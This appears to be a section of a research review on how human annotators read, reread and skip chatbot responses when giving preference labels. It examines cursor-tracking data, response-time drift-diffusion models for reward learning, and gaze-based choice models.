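De Langis and colleagues convert cursor movements into a score from 0 to 5 for each word. The example below uses an invented log for a response that begins "Let the dough rest overnight".

1. **Sum by word.** The program records how long the cursor stays on each character. Suppose it spends 60 ms on the "L", 50 ms on the "e" and 90 ms on the "t". This makes one visit of 200 ms to "Let". The next visits are 90 ms on "the", 300 ms on "dough", 220 ms on "rest" and 700 ms on "overnight". Finally the annotator goes back to "rest" for 180 ms.
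2. **Discard very short and very long visits.** Only visits of 160 to 4,000 ms count. Shorter ones probably mean that the cursor was just passing over the word, and longer ones that the annotator was distracted. The visit to "the" drops out.
3. **Add up the remaining visits.** "Rest" has a first fixation duration of 220 ms and a total reading time of 400 ms.
4. **Standardise.** The four words that remain have an average of 400 ms and a standard deviation of 187 ms. Subtracting the average from a word's total and dividing by the standard deviation gives its z-score.
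5. **Sort into bins.** A z-score below −1 becomes 1, from −1 to −0.5 becomes 2, from −0.5 to 0.5 becomes 3, from 0.5 to 1 becomes 4, and anything from 1 upwards becomes 5. Words without a remaining visit get 0.

| Word | Visits (ms) | Total reading time (ms) | z-score | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let | 200 | 200 | −1.07 | 1 |
| the | 90 | none | none | 0 |
| dough | 300 | 300 | −0.53 | 2 |
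| rest | 220 and 180 | 400 | 0 | 3 |
| overnight | 700 | 700 | 1.60 | 5 |

Word coverage is four out of five words, or 80%. De Langis and colleagues excluded the 1.9% of trials with coverage below 10%. They set the limit this low because people spend almost no time on words like "a" and may sensibly stop reading once a response is clearly worse.

Researchers choose the shortest and longest visits to count. DiLi Lab, which publishes code for the method, uses 160 and 4,000 ms as defaults, but one of its examples uses 200 and 3,000 ms. The example's limits would remove the return to "rest" and reduce the word's total reading time from 400 to 220 ms. If the annotator had stopped on "dough" for five seconds, perhaps to wonder whether the advice was right, the visit would exceed the upper limit. The program would discard it and give the word a 0, the same score as a word the annotator never read.

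The scores are also relative. An annotator who took twice as long over every word would get the same z-scores, so a 5 means only that a word took longer than this annotator's other words. "Overnight" may have taken longest because it has nine letters. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between a word's length and its total reading time, and the five steps don't correct for length. Averaging the scores of all annotators who read a word, as de Langis and colleagues do, hides further differences, because scores of 5, 1 and 0 have the same average as three scores of 2.

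### Does the cursor follow reading the way the eyes do?

Wilcox and colleagues tested their method in two experiments. The first used the Provo Corpus (Luke and Christianson, 2017), which contains eye-tracking data from 84 people reading 55 short paragraphs. New participants read the same paragraphs with the mouse, and their times for each word correlated well with the eye-tracking data. They also correlated better than times from self-paced reading, a common method in which people press a key to see the next word. The cursor, like the eyes, stayed longer on words that were harder to predict from the preceding text.

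Participants sometimes stopped the mouse on individual words, much as the eyes do. At other times they moved it more evenly over the text and slowed down where the text became difficult. When a reader sweeps the mouse this way, the pause recorded on a particular word depends partly on where the software sets the boundaries between words.

The second experiment used ambiguous sentences designed to reveal small delays. In "the brother of the dentist who moved to Lisbon", for example, either person could have moved. English speakers tend to choose the nearer noun, here the dentist, and the mouse data showed this preference with relatively few participants.

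The validation covers single sentences and short paragraphs, but not a prompt with two competing responses, where people also have to decide what to read next. Different people supplied the eye and mouse data for the Provo Corpus, so the correlation shows that words people look at for longer also tend to hold the cursor for longer. It doesn't show how closely an individual annotator's cursor matches their gaze. The blur keeps the two close together while someone is reading, but the cursor can stay on a word after the person has looked away.

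### From looking to thinking

Even a perfect record of where someone looked would not show what they were thinking. Researchers usually assume an "eye–mind link", meaning that people's gaze reflects what they are attending to in order to understand the text. Schotter and Dillon accept this in general but warn that a mental process can affect several gaze measures, each of which can also reflect other processes.

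A long pause may mean that the annotator found a word interesting, but people also pause on words that are long, rare or unexpected, and at the ends of sentences. For example, they look longer at "carrot" in a sentence about using a pump to inflate a large carrot, unless the story is about something like parade balloons. The remark about mayonnaise as a weapon may have held the annotator's attention for the same reason, since it is also out of place in an answer about beef patties.

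It is also hard to tell from a single pause how difficult a reader found the text. He and colleagues compared how long people looked at each word in GREAT with how surprising the word was to a language model. The correlation was statistically significant but only 0.07, so surprise explains very little of the variation in looking time. Differences between readers and recording errors could both contribute to the weak correlation.

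When people's minds wander, their eyes can keep moving through the text without a long pause while they take in little of it. Rare words then slow them down less than usual. A researcher could look for this smaller slowdown in an annotator's data, but would need data on many words to distinguish it from chance.

It is also unclear whether readers understood the words they skipped. Readers often pick up something about the next word at the edge of their vision and can guess some words from context, but they also skip short, common words that make no sense where they appear. This uncertainty matters much more for "not" in a safety warning than for "the". Blurring the text reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because the clear region around the cursor can include parts of neighbouring words.

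Backward eye movements have at least as many explanations. The eyes may have jumped too far, or the reader may be confused, checking a detail, trying to remember the text or playing for time. He and colleagues note that people look back more often in difficult texts. Yet they predicted that people would look back more in better texts, since this could also mean deeper processing. De Langis and colleagues likewise suggest that low word coverage could mean either carelessness or an easy decision. When a measure can be interpreted in several ways, almost any result can seem to make sense afterwards. Having many measures to choose from also makes false positives more likely. If a researcher runs five independent tests at the usual 5% level and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%.

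Psycholinguists deal with this by choosing their measures in advance and changing one thing at a time, such as whether a word appears in a plausible or an implausible sentence. A study of annotators could show two groups the same response, but with a wrong date in one version. If annotators spent longer on the wrong date than on the right one, the researchers would know that at least some had reacted to it, but not whether they had recognised it as an error. The study would also have to use the instructions annotators get in their real work, because people read more slowly and react more strongly to unusual words when proofreading than when reading for meaning.

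## Which parts of the responses annotators read, reread and skip

The PreferRead dataset records how annotators read a prompt and two responses before choosing between them, by having them uncover blurred text with a cursor. Annotators often went back to a response, usually the one they chose, and they skipped more words the further they got into a text. De Langis and colleagues conclude that annotators often make up their minds partway through reading. If so, many preference labels are based largely on how the responses begin.

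### The pairs and the annotators

The researchers picked 1,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness part of the Helpful-Harmless dataset. They left out the longest tenth and pairs in which both responses had fewer than three words. Three native English speakers judged each pair. Prompts averaged 84 words and responses about 136.

Annotators had instructions to read as normally as possible, to read the dialogue and both responses carefully, and to reread anything they wanted to. The website randomized which response appeared on the left, and annotators showed no significant preference for either side. In the results, "chosen" refers to the PreferRead annotator's own choice.

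### Going back to a response

De Langis and colleagues divided each trial into three sections: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. They counted a visit only if the cursor stayed in a section for at least a second, which excludes most accidental crossings. They counted a section as re-read if the annotator left it for another and later came back.

The annotators re-read at least one section in 54% of trials. They went back to the response they chose in 38.4% of trials, to the rejected response in 25.4% and to the prompt in 26.1%. They returned to the prompt about as often as to the rejected response, although the researchers describe returns to the prompt as rare in their abstract.

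In 74.0% of trials with re-reading, annotators chose the response they visited last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this last visit was a final check before submitting. That is plausible, but a mouse log doesn't show when someone decided. An annotator may return to confirm a decision, or may decide because of something they notice on the second visit.

Few annotators re-read in all ten trials or in none, so re-reading is not simply a fixed habit. Annotators also re-read no more often when the two responses were similar in meaning, as measured by a language model. They may still re-read because the choice is hard, since similarity in meaning is a poor guide to difficulty. Two responses can say nearly the same thing but differ in one important fact, or say quite different things and be equally helpful.

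Annotators moved between sections 2.47 times on average. Reading the prompt and then each response once takes two moves, and every re-read section adds at least one more. Based on the re-reading rates, the average should be at least 2.9 if annotators always visited all three sections. Some may have skipped a whole section or spent less than a second on it. In 17.73% of cases, annotators went back and forth between the two responses.

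### Which words annotators skipped

On average, annotators skipped 21.71 words in the response they rejected and 15.63 in the one they chose. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it is only about six words, less than 5% of an average response. Annotators rarely skipped words at the beginning, apart from the label "Assistant:". They skipped more as the response went on, especially if they rejected it.

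The paper doesn't define a skipped word, and its counts of skipped words don't match its figures for word coverage. Annotators paused for at least 160 ms on 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of the words in the prompts. In a 136-word response, about 61 words would have no such pause, roughly three to four times the number reported as skipped. "Skipped" must have a stricter meaning, perhaps that the cursor never touched the word.

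Averages also can't show how many annotators stopped early. An average of 22 skipped words in a 130-word response could mean that every annotator skipped about 22 words, which is ordinary skimming, or that one in three stopped halfway and the others read every word. Only in the second case would some labels be based on half the response. The last word each annotator paused on would help to distinguish the two.

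### What an early stop can miss

In one PreferRead item, a user asks how many egg yolks to eat a day, gets a long, muddled answer, and then asks, "That isn't too fatty?" One response begins with the opinion that an egg yolk isn't as high in fat as butter, and ends by calling the question "awfully vague" and asking how it can help. The other begins by agreeing that yolk is a "fairly saturated fat" and ends by advising the user to eat eggs in moderation and not to aim for particular types or amounts.

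An annotator who read only the first sentence of each response would be choosing between a reassuring answer and a worrying one. After reading both to the end, the choice would be between a response that brushes the user off and one that offers some advice. Two annotators could therefore sincerely judge which response is more helpful while basing their judgments on different text.

The responses about eggs are so short that many people would finish them. Stopping early is riskier with long responses, partly because mistakes tend to come near the end. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports this pattern for unsupported statements in long AI-written summaries, for example of 800 words. De Langis and colleagues recommend that task designers consider adding comprehension questions about the later part of each response.

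### Reading behaviour and agreement

The three annotators of a pair often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which corresponds to agreement in about 62.5% of comparisons if both answers are equally common. De Langis and colleagues examined whether annotators who agreed with each other had read differently from those who disagreed:

| Behaviour | Annotators who agreed | Annotators who disagreed | p |
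|---|---|---|---|
| Re-read a section | about 56% (estimate) | about 50% (estimate) | 0.001 |
| Looped between responses | about 16% (estimate) | about 20% (estimate) | 0.002 |
| Moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 | 0.001 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | 0.006 |
| Word coverage | 58% | 57% | 0.683 |
| Overlap in the words they dwelt on | 16% | 13% | 0.021 |

The paper gives only chi-square statistics for re-reading and loops, so the percentages in those two rows are estimates. With three annotators per pair, there are about 3,000 comparisons between two annotators, so the chi-square of 11.25 for re-reading corresponds to a correlation of √(11.25 / 3,000), or about 0.06, and a difference of about 6 percentage points. The chi-square of 9.42 for loops corresponds to a difference of about 4 points.

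All the differences are small. The extra 23 ms per word adds about 6 seconds to the roughly 90 seconds that two average responses take. A loop is also weak evidence about an individual label, since annotators disagree in an estimated 43% of comparisons with a loop and 36% of those without one.

The p-values are probably also too low, because the tests assume that every comparison is independent even though each annotator took part in about 20 of them. One unusually slow reader who often disagrees with others therefore counts many times. The researchers corrected the p-values for the number of tests, which is why they treat 0.021 as just short of significant, but this correction doesn't account for repeated annotators.

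Re-reading goes with agreement and loops go with disagreement, even though a loop involves re-reading. The paper defines a loop in one place as going back and forth at least once and in another as at least twice. The stricter definition would explain the result, because an annotator who returns to a response once may be checking a decision, while one who keeps switching may be unable to decide. Difficult pairs could also cause the slow reading, the loops and the disagreement, in which case telling annotators to switch less would not make their labels more reliable.

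The last row of the table shows that when two annotators chose the same response, both dwelt on only 16% of the words that at least one of them dwelt on. Some of the low overlap is measurement noise, but people can reach the same choice after dwelling on largely different words.

Word coverage hardly differed between the two groups, and de Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm label quality. But two annotators who stop reading before a serious error can both prefer the faulty response. A better test would use pairs in which the researchers know where the error is and which response is better.

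### Why annotators might skip endings

De Langis and colleagues suspect that annotators often recognise the weaker response early and then read less of it. This could explain the six-word gap between chosen and rejected responses, but so could rereading. Annotators went back to their chosen response more often, and each visit gave them another chance to uncover words they had missed, so they may have skipped the same number of words in both responses the first time. Counting only the first visit would test this. Another possibility is that annotators who happen to read less of a response find less in it to like.

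The interface may have encouraged skipping too. Uncovering text with a mouse is slow, and because the pay was fixed, finishing sooner meant earning more per hour. But blurring can't be the whole reason, because when Chang and colleagues recorded people reading ordinary, unblurred text, readers still paid more attention to the early part of a response, and some stopped partway through.

Broukhim and colleagues compared listeners, who had to play each response to the end before rating it, with readers, who could move on whenever they liked. A trial took listeners 136 seconds on average and readers 79. Skipping may have contributed to the low agreement between the two groups, but its effect can't be isolated because listening differs from reading in other ways.

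Finally, people may speed up because the end of a text is easier to predict than the beginning. In *Eye Movements in Information-Seeking Reading*, Shubi and Berzak (2023) analysed recordings of 269 people reading paragraphs from newspaper articles. The paragraphs averaged 109 words, not much shorter than a PreferRead response. One group read each paragraph before seeing a question about it, so they had no reason to stop early, but they still spent less time per word as they went on.

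The other group saw the question first. They read quickly until they reached the passage with the relevant information, slowed down there and then sped up again. They spent about 55 ms less per word after that passage than on it, compared with a drop of 14 ms in the first group. Word skipping followed a similar pattern. So some of the speeding up happens in any reading, but readers also speed up because they have found what they need.

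Both could apply to annotators. However, someone looking for the answer to a question can tell when they have found it, while an annotator judging helpfulness has to read the rest of a response to know that it contains no dangerous advice.

If annotators judge mainly by openings, a reward model should be able to learn their preferences from openings. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of responses in several preference datasets and trained reward models on what remained. A model trained on full responses from one dataset picked the better response in 75.85% of pairs in a standard test. Training on only the first 40% of each response gave 76.35%, and training on the first quarter gave 69.92%. These results are consistent with annotators stopping early, but also with good responses tending to start well. Some of the datasets also contain labels made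 by AI models, so the results can't establish how people read.

### Moving an error from the start to the end

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could write two versions of a response that differ only in whether a serious error, such as a wrong medication dose, comes near the start or the end. Annotators would compare each version with a correct but somewhat plainer response. If they reject the faulty response less often when the error comes late, the end of a response influences their labels less than the start.

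Changing the conditions would help explain why. If the slow interface causes the effect, it should shrink with ordinary text. If annotators stop because they have already decided, the effect should be largest when the opening of one response is clearly better. If they skip only what they can predict, people reading ordinary text should often notice an unexpected dose, even in the last sentence. A control group that reads the same texts without having to choose would show how much people speed up anyway.

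No published study appears to have done this with preference labels. The closest is a study of code review, in which programmers check each other's changes for mistakes. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people to review a change spread over five files. The researchers had secretly put one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants.

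One bug denied some customers a promised 10% discount. 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it when it was in the first file, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last (p = 0.011). Participants found the other bug, which caused wrong shipping costs, 52% of the time when it came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.346). Afterwards, more than 70% said that neither bug's position had affected whether they found it. Asking annotators whether they overlook endings may therefore reveal little.

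The reviewers read ordinary text and had no second version to compare it with, so neither blurring nor an early choice between two options can explain the result. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that reviewers' attention fades or their working memory fills up. Either is more likely during these long reviews, where the first file alone was on screen for more than eight minutes on average, than while reading a 136-word response.

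A late error can also matter less to a judge that skips nothing. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) describes a similar experiment with AI models that judge whether answers are correct. One model accepted 61.0% of the answers when the researchers inserted false statements before the accompanying reasoning and 86.0% when they inserted them after it, although the model received the whole text both times. People may likewise give more weight to an early error even if they read every word. To rule this out, researchers would have to require some annotators, picked at random, to uncover both responses to the end before choosing. If the late error still had less influence on their choices, early stopping could not be the only reason.

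## How annotators reach a choice, and what their response times show

Two annotators can give the same label even if one chose within seconds and the other hesitated for a minute. Their response times, measured from when an item appears to when they choose, may show how strongly each preferred the chosen response, which the label does not record. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decision-making in psychology, predicts that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Researchers have recently used it to learn from response times as well as choices. This works in simulations and for short choices about money, but it failed in a test with annotators who had read and compared chatbot responses.

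### A choice as a build-up of evidence

Roger Ratcliff introduced the model in 1978 to explain how people retrieve memories. For an annotator comparing responses A and B, it works as follows:

1. The evidence starts at 0, which favours neither response.
2. It drifts at a constant rate d, the difference in value between A and B for this annotator. If A is better, d is positive and the evidence tends to rise.
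3. Random noise pushes the evidence up and down along the way. In each hundredth of a unit of time, the drift adds 0.01 × d and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1.
4. When the evidence reaches +1, the annotator picks A. When it reaches −1, the annotator picks B.

At d = 1, the noise in a single step is typically ten times as large as the drift. Over many steps the noise partly cancels out while the drift adds up, so the better response usually wins. If d is the size of the difference, the probability that the better response wins and the mean time to a choice are

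P(better response wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2d))

mean time = tanh(d) / d

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 at d = 0 towards 1 for large d. If the two responses are equally good, each wins half the time and the mean time is 1.

| Difference in value (d) | Better response wins | Mean time | Standard deviation of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
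| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. On average, a choice at d = 2 takes about half as long as one at d = 0.2. But individual times vary so much that a single fast choice is weak evidence of a strong preference.

Studies of simple choices mostly support the link between speed and strength of preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people chose faster between foods when they liked one much more, and more slowly between gambles when they were nearly indifferent. It also cites exceptions, such as people who deliberate for a long time between two options because they value both highly. The basic model also implies that choosing the worse option takes as long, on average, as choosing the better one. But *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah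 and Jordan, 2025) notes that errors are often faster than correct answers in difficult tasks. Psychologists account for this by letting the evidence start at a random point instead of 0.

### What time adds to the Bradley-Terry model

The drift-diffusion model gives the same probability for each choice as the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 2d, but it also predicts how long the choice takes.

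Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. If d rises from 2 to 3, the better response wins 99.8% of the time instead of 98.2%. In 100 comparisons, the worse response would win about twice in one case and probably never in the other, so it would take many choices to tell the two apart. The mean time, however, falls by 31%, from 0.48 to 0.33. When preferences are weak, choices change more than times do. If d rises from 0 to 0.2, the probability of winning rises from 50% to 60%, but the mean time falls by only about 1%. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. Every skip records the same choice, but a quick skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one.

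Times can also separate a strong preference from a cautious annotator. A cautious annotator waits for more evidence, which the model represents by moving the boundaries from ±1 to ±a. The formulas become

P(better response wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

mean time = a · tanh(ad) / d

An annotator with d = 2 and boundaries at ±1 picks the better response 98% of the time. So does one with d = 1 and boundaries at ±2, because the probability depends only on the product of d and the boundary distance. But the first annotator takes 0.48 units of time on average, while the second, who is more cautious, takes 1.93.

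Most methods for learning from response times use the fact that, under these formulas, the average choice divided by the mean time gives d. This holds when a choice of A counts as +1, a choice of B counts as −1, and the boundaries are at ±1, which makes the average choice tanh(d). At d = 2, for example, the average choice is 0.96 and the mean time is 0.48, and 0.96 / 0.48 = 2.

### Theorems and simulations

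*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* applies this ratio directly. Doing so requires averages, so the same person has to judge the same pair several times, which rarely happens in preference datasets.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid the repetition by training a model to predict the mean time for each pair. An error in this prediction would normally distort the result. If the true difference is 1 and the predicted time is 10% too long, the ratio comes to 0.91. They therefore start with a rough estimate of the difference, for example from the choices alone, and train the reward model to minimise

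(choice − (T − t) · r₀ − r · t)²

where T is the recorded time, t the predicted time, r₀ the rough estimate and r the final one. The middle term corrects for the gap between recorded and predicted time. If t and r₀ are both 10% too high, the final estimate is 1.01 instead of 0.91.

For scores that depend linearly on the features of a response, Sawarni and colleagues proved that the error of a method based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the scores. The error of their method, which also uses response times, grows much more slowly. In one simulation with 2,000 comparisons, using the times reduced the mean squared error of the learned scores from 17.1 to 9.5. The method also worked in a test on AI-generated pictures from a public dataset, but a program produced both the choices and the times according to the drift-diffusion model, so the test did not check whether people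 behave as that model predicts.

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, makes weaker assumptions because it uses only the order of the response times, and only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. Suppose an annotator makes three choices in 20, 35 and 50 seconds. The method ranks the choices from fastest to slowest and adds an anchor, an artificial item with a score of 0, at the bottom. It then trains the reward model to make this ranking probable under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. In this model, each remaining item comes next with a probability proportional to exp(s), where s is the score difference between the chosen and the rejected response.

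If the reward model gives the three comparisons differences of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, from fastest to slowest, the ranking has a probability of 0.16. With differences of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7, the probability is 0.04. Both sets of scores fit equally well under a Bradley-Terry model, because they give the three choices the same combined probability. The anchor keeps the direction right, since a comparison can rank above 0 only if the chosen response has the higher score. With a single comparison, the ranking contains only that comparison and the anchor, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Developers can therefore mix labels that have response times with labels that don't.

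Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on small simulated datasets with 50 comparisons from groups that differed in speed. When the drift-diffusion model generated the data, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for Bradley-Terry, which does not use response times. When times were compared across groups instead of within them, ResponseRank's accuracy fell to 69.9%, worse than not using times at all.

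### When annotators want different things

Response times could also help when annotators disagree because their preferences differ. Suppose 70% of annotators mildly prefer A, with a difference in value of d = 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with d = −3. Annotators choose A in 62% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on the choices gives A the higher score. But the average of d is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2, which favours B.

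People who pick B take 0.43 units on average, while people who pick A take 0.76, which reflects the stronger feelings on B's side. But dividing the average choice by the mean time doesn't recover the average preference. The result is 0.23 / 0.63, or 0.37, which favours A even more than the choices alone do. The ratio recovers the preference of one person, or of people with the same preference, but not the average preference of a mixed group.

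Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this problem by weighting each choice by its response time. With boundaries at ±1, a choice made after 0.2 units of time gets a weight of about 4, one made after 0.5 units gets about 1, and one made after a full unit gets only 0.16. They prove that as the number of annotators grows, the weighted average approaches the true average preference (−0.2 in the example), even if each annotator makes a single choice and remains anonymous.

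The result depends on all annotators having the same boundaries, which the method estimates mainly from the fastest responses. If caution varies, the estimate approaches the boundary of the least cautious annotators, and a few hasty people could distort the weights for everyone. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating separate boundaries for known groups, such as annotators who used different interfaces. The method would also count a fast, random click by someone who hadn't read the responses as a very strong preference.

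Averaging drift across people treats a drift of 3 in one person as three times as important as a drift of 1 in another. This makes sense if a higher drift always reflects stronger feelings, but a person may also decide quickly because they know the subject well. Even with perfect measurements, developers would have to decide whether a 30% minority with strong preferences should outweigh a 70% majority with mild ones.

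Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a reward model that adapts to new people without further training. It takes a few of a person's earlier comparisons along with a new pair and predicts what that person will choose. They prove that a simplified, one-layer version can remain wrong about some people no matter how many of their choices it is given. The reason is again that choices barely distinguish strong preferences from even stronger ones. A person who picks A 98% of the time looks almost the same as one who picks it 99.8% of the time. In the paper's analysis, adding response times makes correct adaptation possible.

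### Choices about money

Two of these methods have been tested on real response times, from an experiment in which people chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one up to a year later. Echenique and colleagues (2025) fitted the drift-diffusion model to 100 of each person's choices and used it to predict 40 others. The predictions were wrong in 6% of cases on average, and the model did better with response times than with choices alone.

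For their 2026 paper, Echenique and colleagues pooled 13,793 choices by 98 people and removed the names. They then tried to recover the group's average preference, in particular how people traded off money against delay. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, which left little room for improvement. The estimate that also used response times reached about 0.998.

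These choices suit the method because each involves only two sums of money and a delay. People can take in the options quickly, so most of the differences in response time can come from deciding.

### The problem of reading time

Annotators of chatbot responses have far more to read. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, a 2025 paper, annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses. Psychologists use the term non-decision time for the part of a response time spent taking in the options rather than weighing them. For long texts, it can easily exceed the time spent deciding.

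Raw response times mainly measure how long the responses are and how fast the annotator reads. Suppose an annotator needs two seconds to decide when the preference is strong and four when it is weak. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) estimates that people read AI-written text at about 233 ms per word. At that speed, nine extra words add about two seconds, as much as the difference in decision time between a strong and a weak preference. A pair of responses with 500 words in total takes 70 seconds longer to read than a pair with 200. The longer pair takes 100 seconds for someone who reads at 200 ms per word and 150 seconds for someone who reads at 300 ms.

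Annotators also form opinions as they read, and some versions of the drift-diffusion model let the drift change with where the person is looking. Subtracting the reading time would then remove part of the decision time as well.

### A test with real annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair, which also records how long each annotation took. To correct for reading speed, they compared times only within the same annotator. To correct for length, they sorted the pairs into eight groups by length and compared only pairs in the same group. They also trained reward models with other signs of preference strength in place of response time, and scored them on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models:

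| Signal of preference strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Strength stated by the annotator (slight or clear) | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Ranking comparisons by response time did no better than ranking them at random, and both did worse than ignoring preference strength. The gain from using stated strength was too small to rule out chance. Ranking by agreement among annotators did help, so ranking comparisons by strength can work. But agreement is expensive to collect because it takes several annotators per pair, whereas recording response times costs almost nothing.

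Correlations in the dataset help explain this result. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the responses but only −0.08 with agreement, meaning that faster choices went with slightly more agreement. Correcting for length weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. Longer pairs tended to have slightly less agreement, so length accounted for some of the weak link between time and agreement. Comparing times within annotators helped slightly, since the correlation across all annotators was only −0.05.

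This is one dataset, and its response times are a poor measure of how long the choice took, because they include the time annotators spent rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, saying how strong their preference was and giving reasons. A task with a single click might give a better measure. In PreferRead, which had no such extra questions, de Langis and colleagues found that annotators who disagreed had read slightly more slowly, as the model would predict.

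### Other corrections for reading time

The remaining methods correct for non-decision time mathematically, but none of these corrections has been shown to work for long texts. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* assumes that each person's non-decision time is known and is the same for every pair, so researchers can subtract it from the response time. That assumption is reasonable for choices between snacks, but not for choices between responses of very different lengths.

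Sawarni and colleagues also subtract an estimate of non-decision time, and they prove that small mistakes in it do little harm. In the most favourable case, halving the mistake reduces the resulting error to a quarter. But if reading takes 100 seconds and the estimate is off by 5%, it is off by five seconds. That is longer than the whole decision in the example above, so a guarantee about small mistakes is of little use there. Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text.

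Echenique and colleagues extended their 2026 method to estimate the non-decision time from the data, provided it is the same for everyone, and left varying times to future research. For long responses, they suggest adding a feature to the drift formula to represent the extra difficulty. This is a doubtful substitute for letting the non-decision time vary, because extra reading delays the choice without favouring either response, while a term added to the drift pushes the evidence towards one of them.

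Length is also only a rough guide to reading time, because annotators often skip the ends of responses. With a dataset like PreferRead, researchers could make a better correction by predicting each response time from the words the annotator read and that annotator's usual speed. They could then test whether the time left unexplained predicts how other annotators judge the same pair. If it doesn't, even in a task with a single click, response times add little to labels for long texts.

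## Whether looking longer at a response predicts choosing it

When people choose between two faces, snacks or pictures, they usually look a little longer at the one they pick. The evidence for chatbot responses is less consistent. Readers who saw two responses side by side tended to spend more time on the one they preferred, but in a study that showed the responses one after the other, readers spent more time per word on the rejected ones. Looking longer could predict a choice because looking influences the decision, or because people look longer at what they have already decided to pick.

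### Faces and the gaze cascade

In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (2003), Shimojo, Simion and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. People looked at both faces equally at first, then increasingly at the one they chose. *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments* reports that this shift starts about 0.6 seconds before the choice. Shimojo and colleagues called this shift the gaze cascade and explained it as a feedback loop, in which people look more at what they like and looking at it makes them like it more.

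To test whether looking at a face affects preference for it, researchers controlled where people looked. According to *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, making people turn their eyes to one face more often shifted preferences towards it by about 10%, while showing a face for longer without any eye movement did not. *Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time* reports a later replication in which people preferred the face they had seen for longer 57% of the time. When asked which face was rounder, they picked that face only 50% of the time, so they weren't simply choosing the face they had seen for longer.

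### A model in which looking adds weight

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, added gaze to the drift-diffusion model. In their attentional drift-diffusion model, the option a person isn't looking at counts for less. If r_A and r_B are the values of options A and B, the evidence drifts at these rates:

looking at A: d · (r_A − θ · r_B)

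looking at B: d · (θ · r_A − r_B)

Positive values favour A and negative values favour B. The constant d sets the speed, and θ is the weight given to the option the person isn't looking at. At θ = 1 gaze makes no difference, and at θ = 0 the person ignores that option completely.

Krajbich and colleagues tested the model on 39 students, who rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices between pairs of them. Afterwards, each student had to eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial. The model fit the group's data best with θ = 0.3, d = 0.2 per second and boundaries at ±1.

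With these numbers, if snack A has a rating of 5 and snack B a rating of 8, the evidence moves towards B at 1.3 per second while the student looks at B. While the student looks at A, it moves towards A at 0.52 per second, even though A has the lower rating. If both snacks have a rating of 5, the evidence moves at 0.7 per second towards whichever one the student is looking at. With the drift averaged over the whole trial, a student who spends 60% of the time looking at A will choose it about 67% of the time. For two snacks rated 2, the same division of time gives only 57%, because the model multiplies gaze by value.

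Under the formula, if options A and B are both rated −5, looking at A moves the evidence towards B. An annotator choosing between two poor responses might therefore look longer at the one they reject. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers left disliked snacks out of the choices.

### Does gaze cause the choice or follow it?

The students were more likely to choose a snack they had looked at for longer, even after the researchers corrected for the ratings. Apart from the first and last looks in each trial, the length of a look didn't depend significantly on how much the student liked the snack, which counts against the explanation that liking a snack made them look longer. Krajbich and colleagues also tried a model in which evidence affects gaze but not the reverse. It reproduced the link between looking time and choice only by predicting too many looks per trial. They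 still warned that their data alone could not establish a causal effect.

Other experiments suggest that gaze follows the decision. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* points out that people also look more at the option they pick in tasks unrelated to preference, and even when researchers ask them to choose the item they don't want. Looking at an unwanted item can hardly be making people like it. They may just be looking at whichever option fits the question.

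Gaze could also follow a preference that is still forming. In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) treat looking as a way to gather information. They calculate that looking at an option is useful when it seems good but its value is still uncertain. Someone who follows this strategy will look more at promising options before deciding, and what they see can still change the decision.

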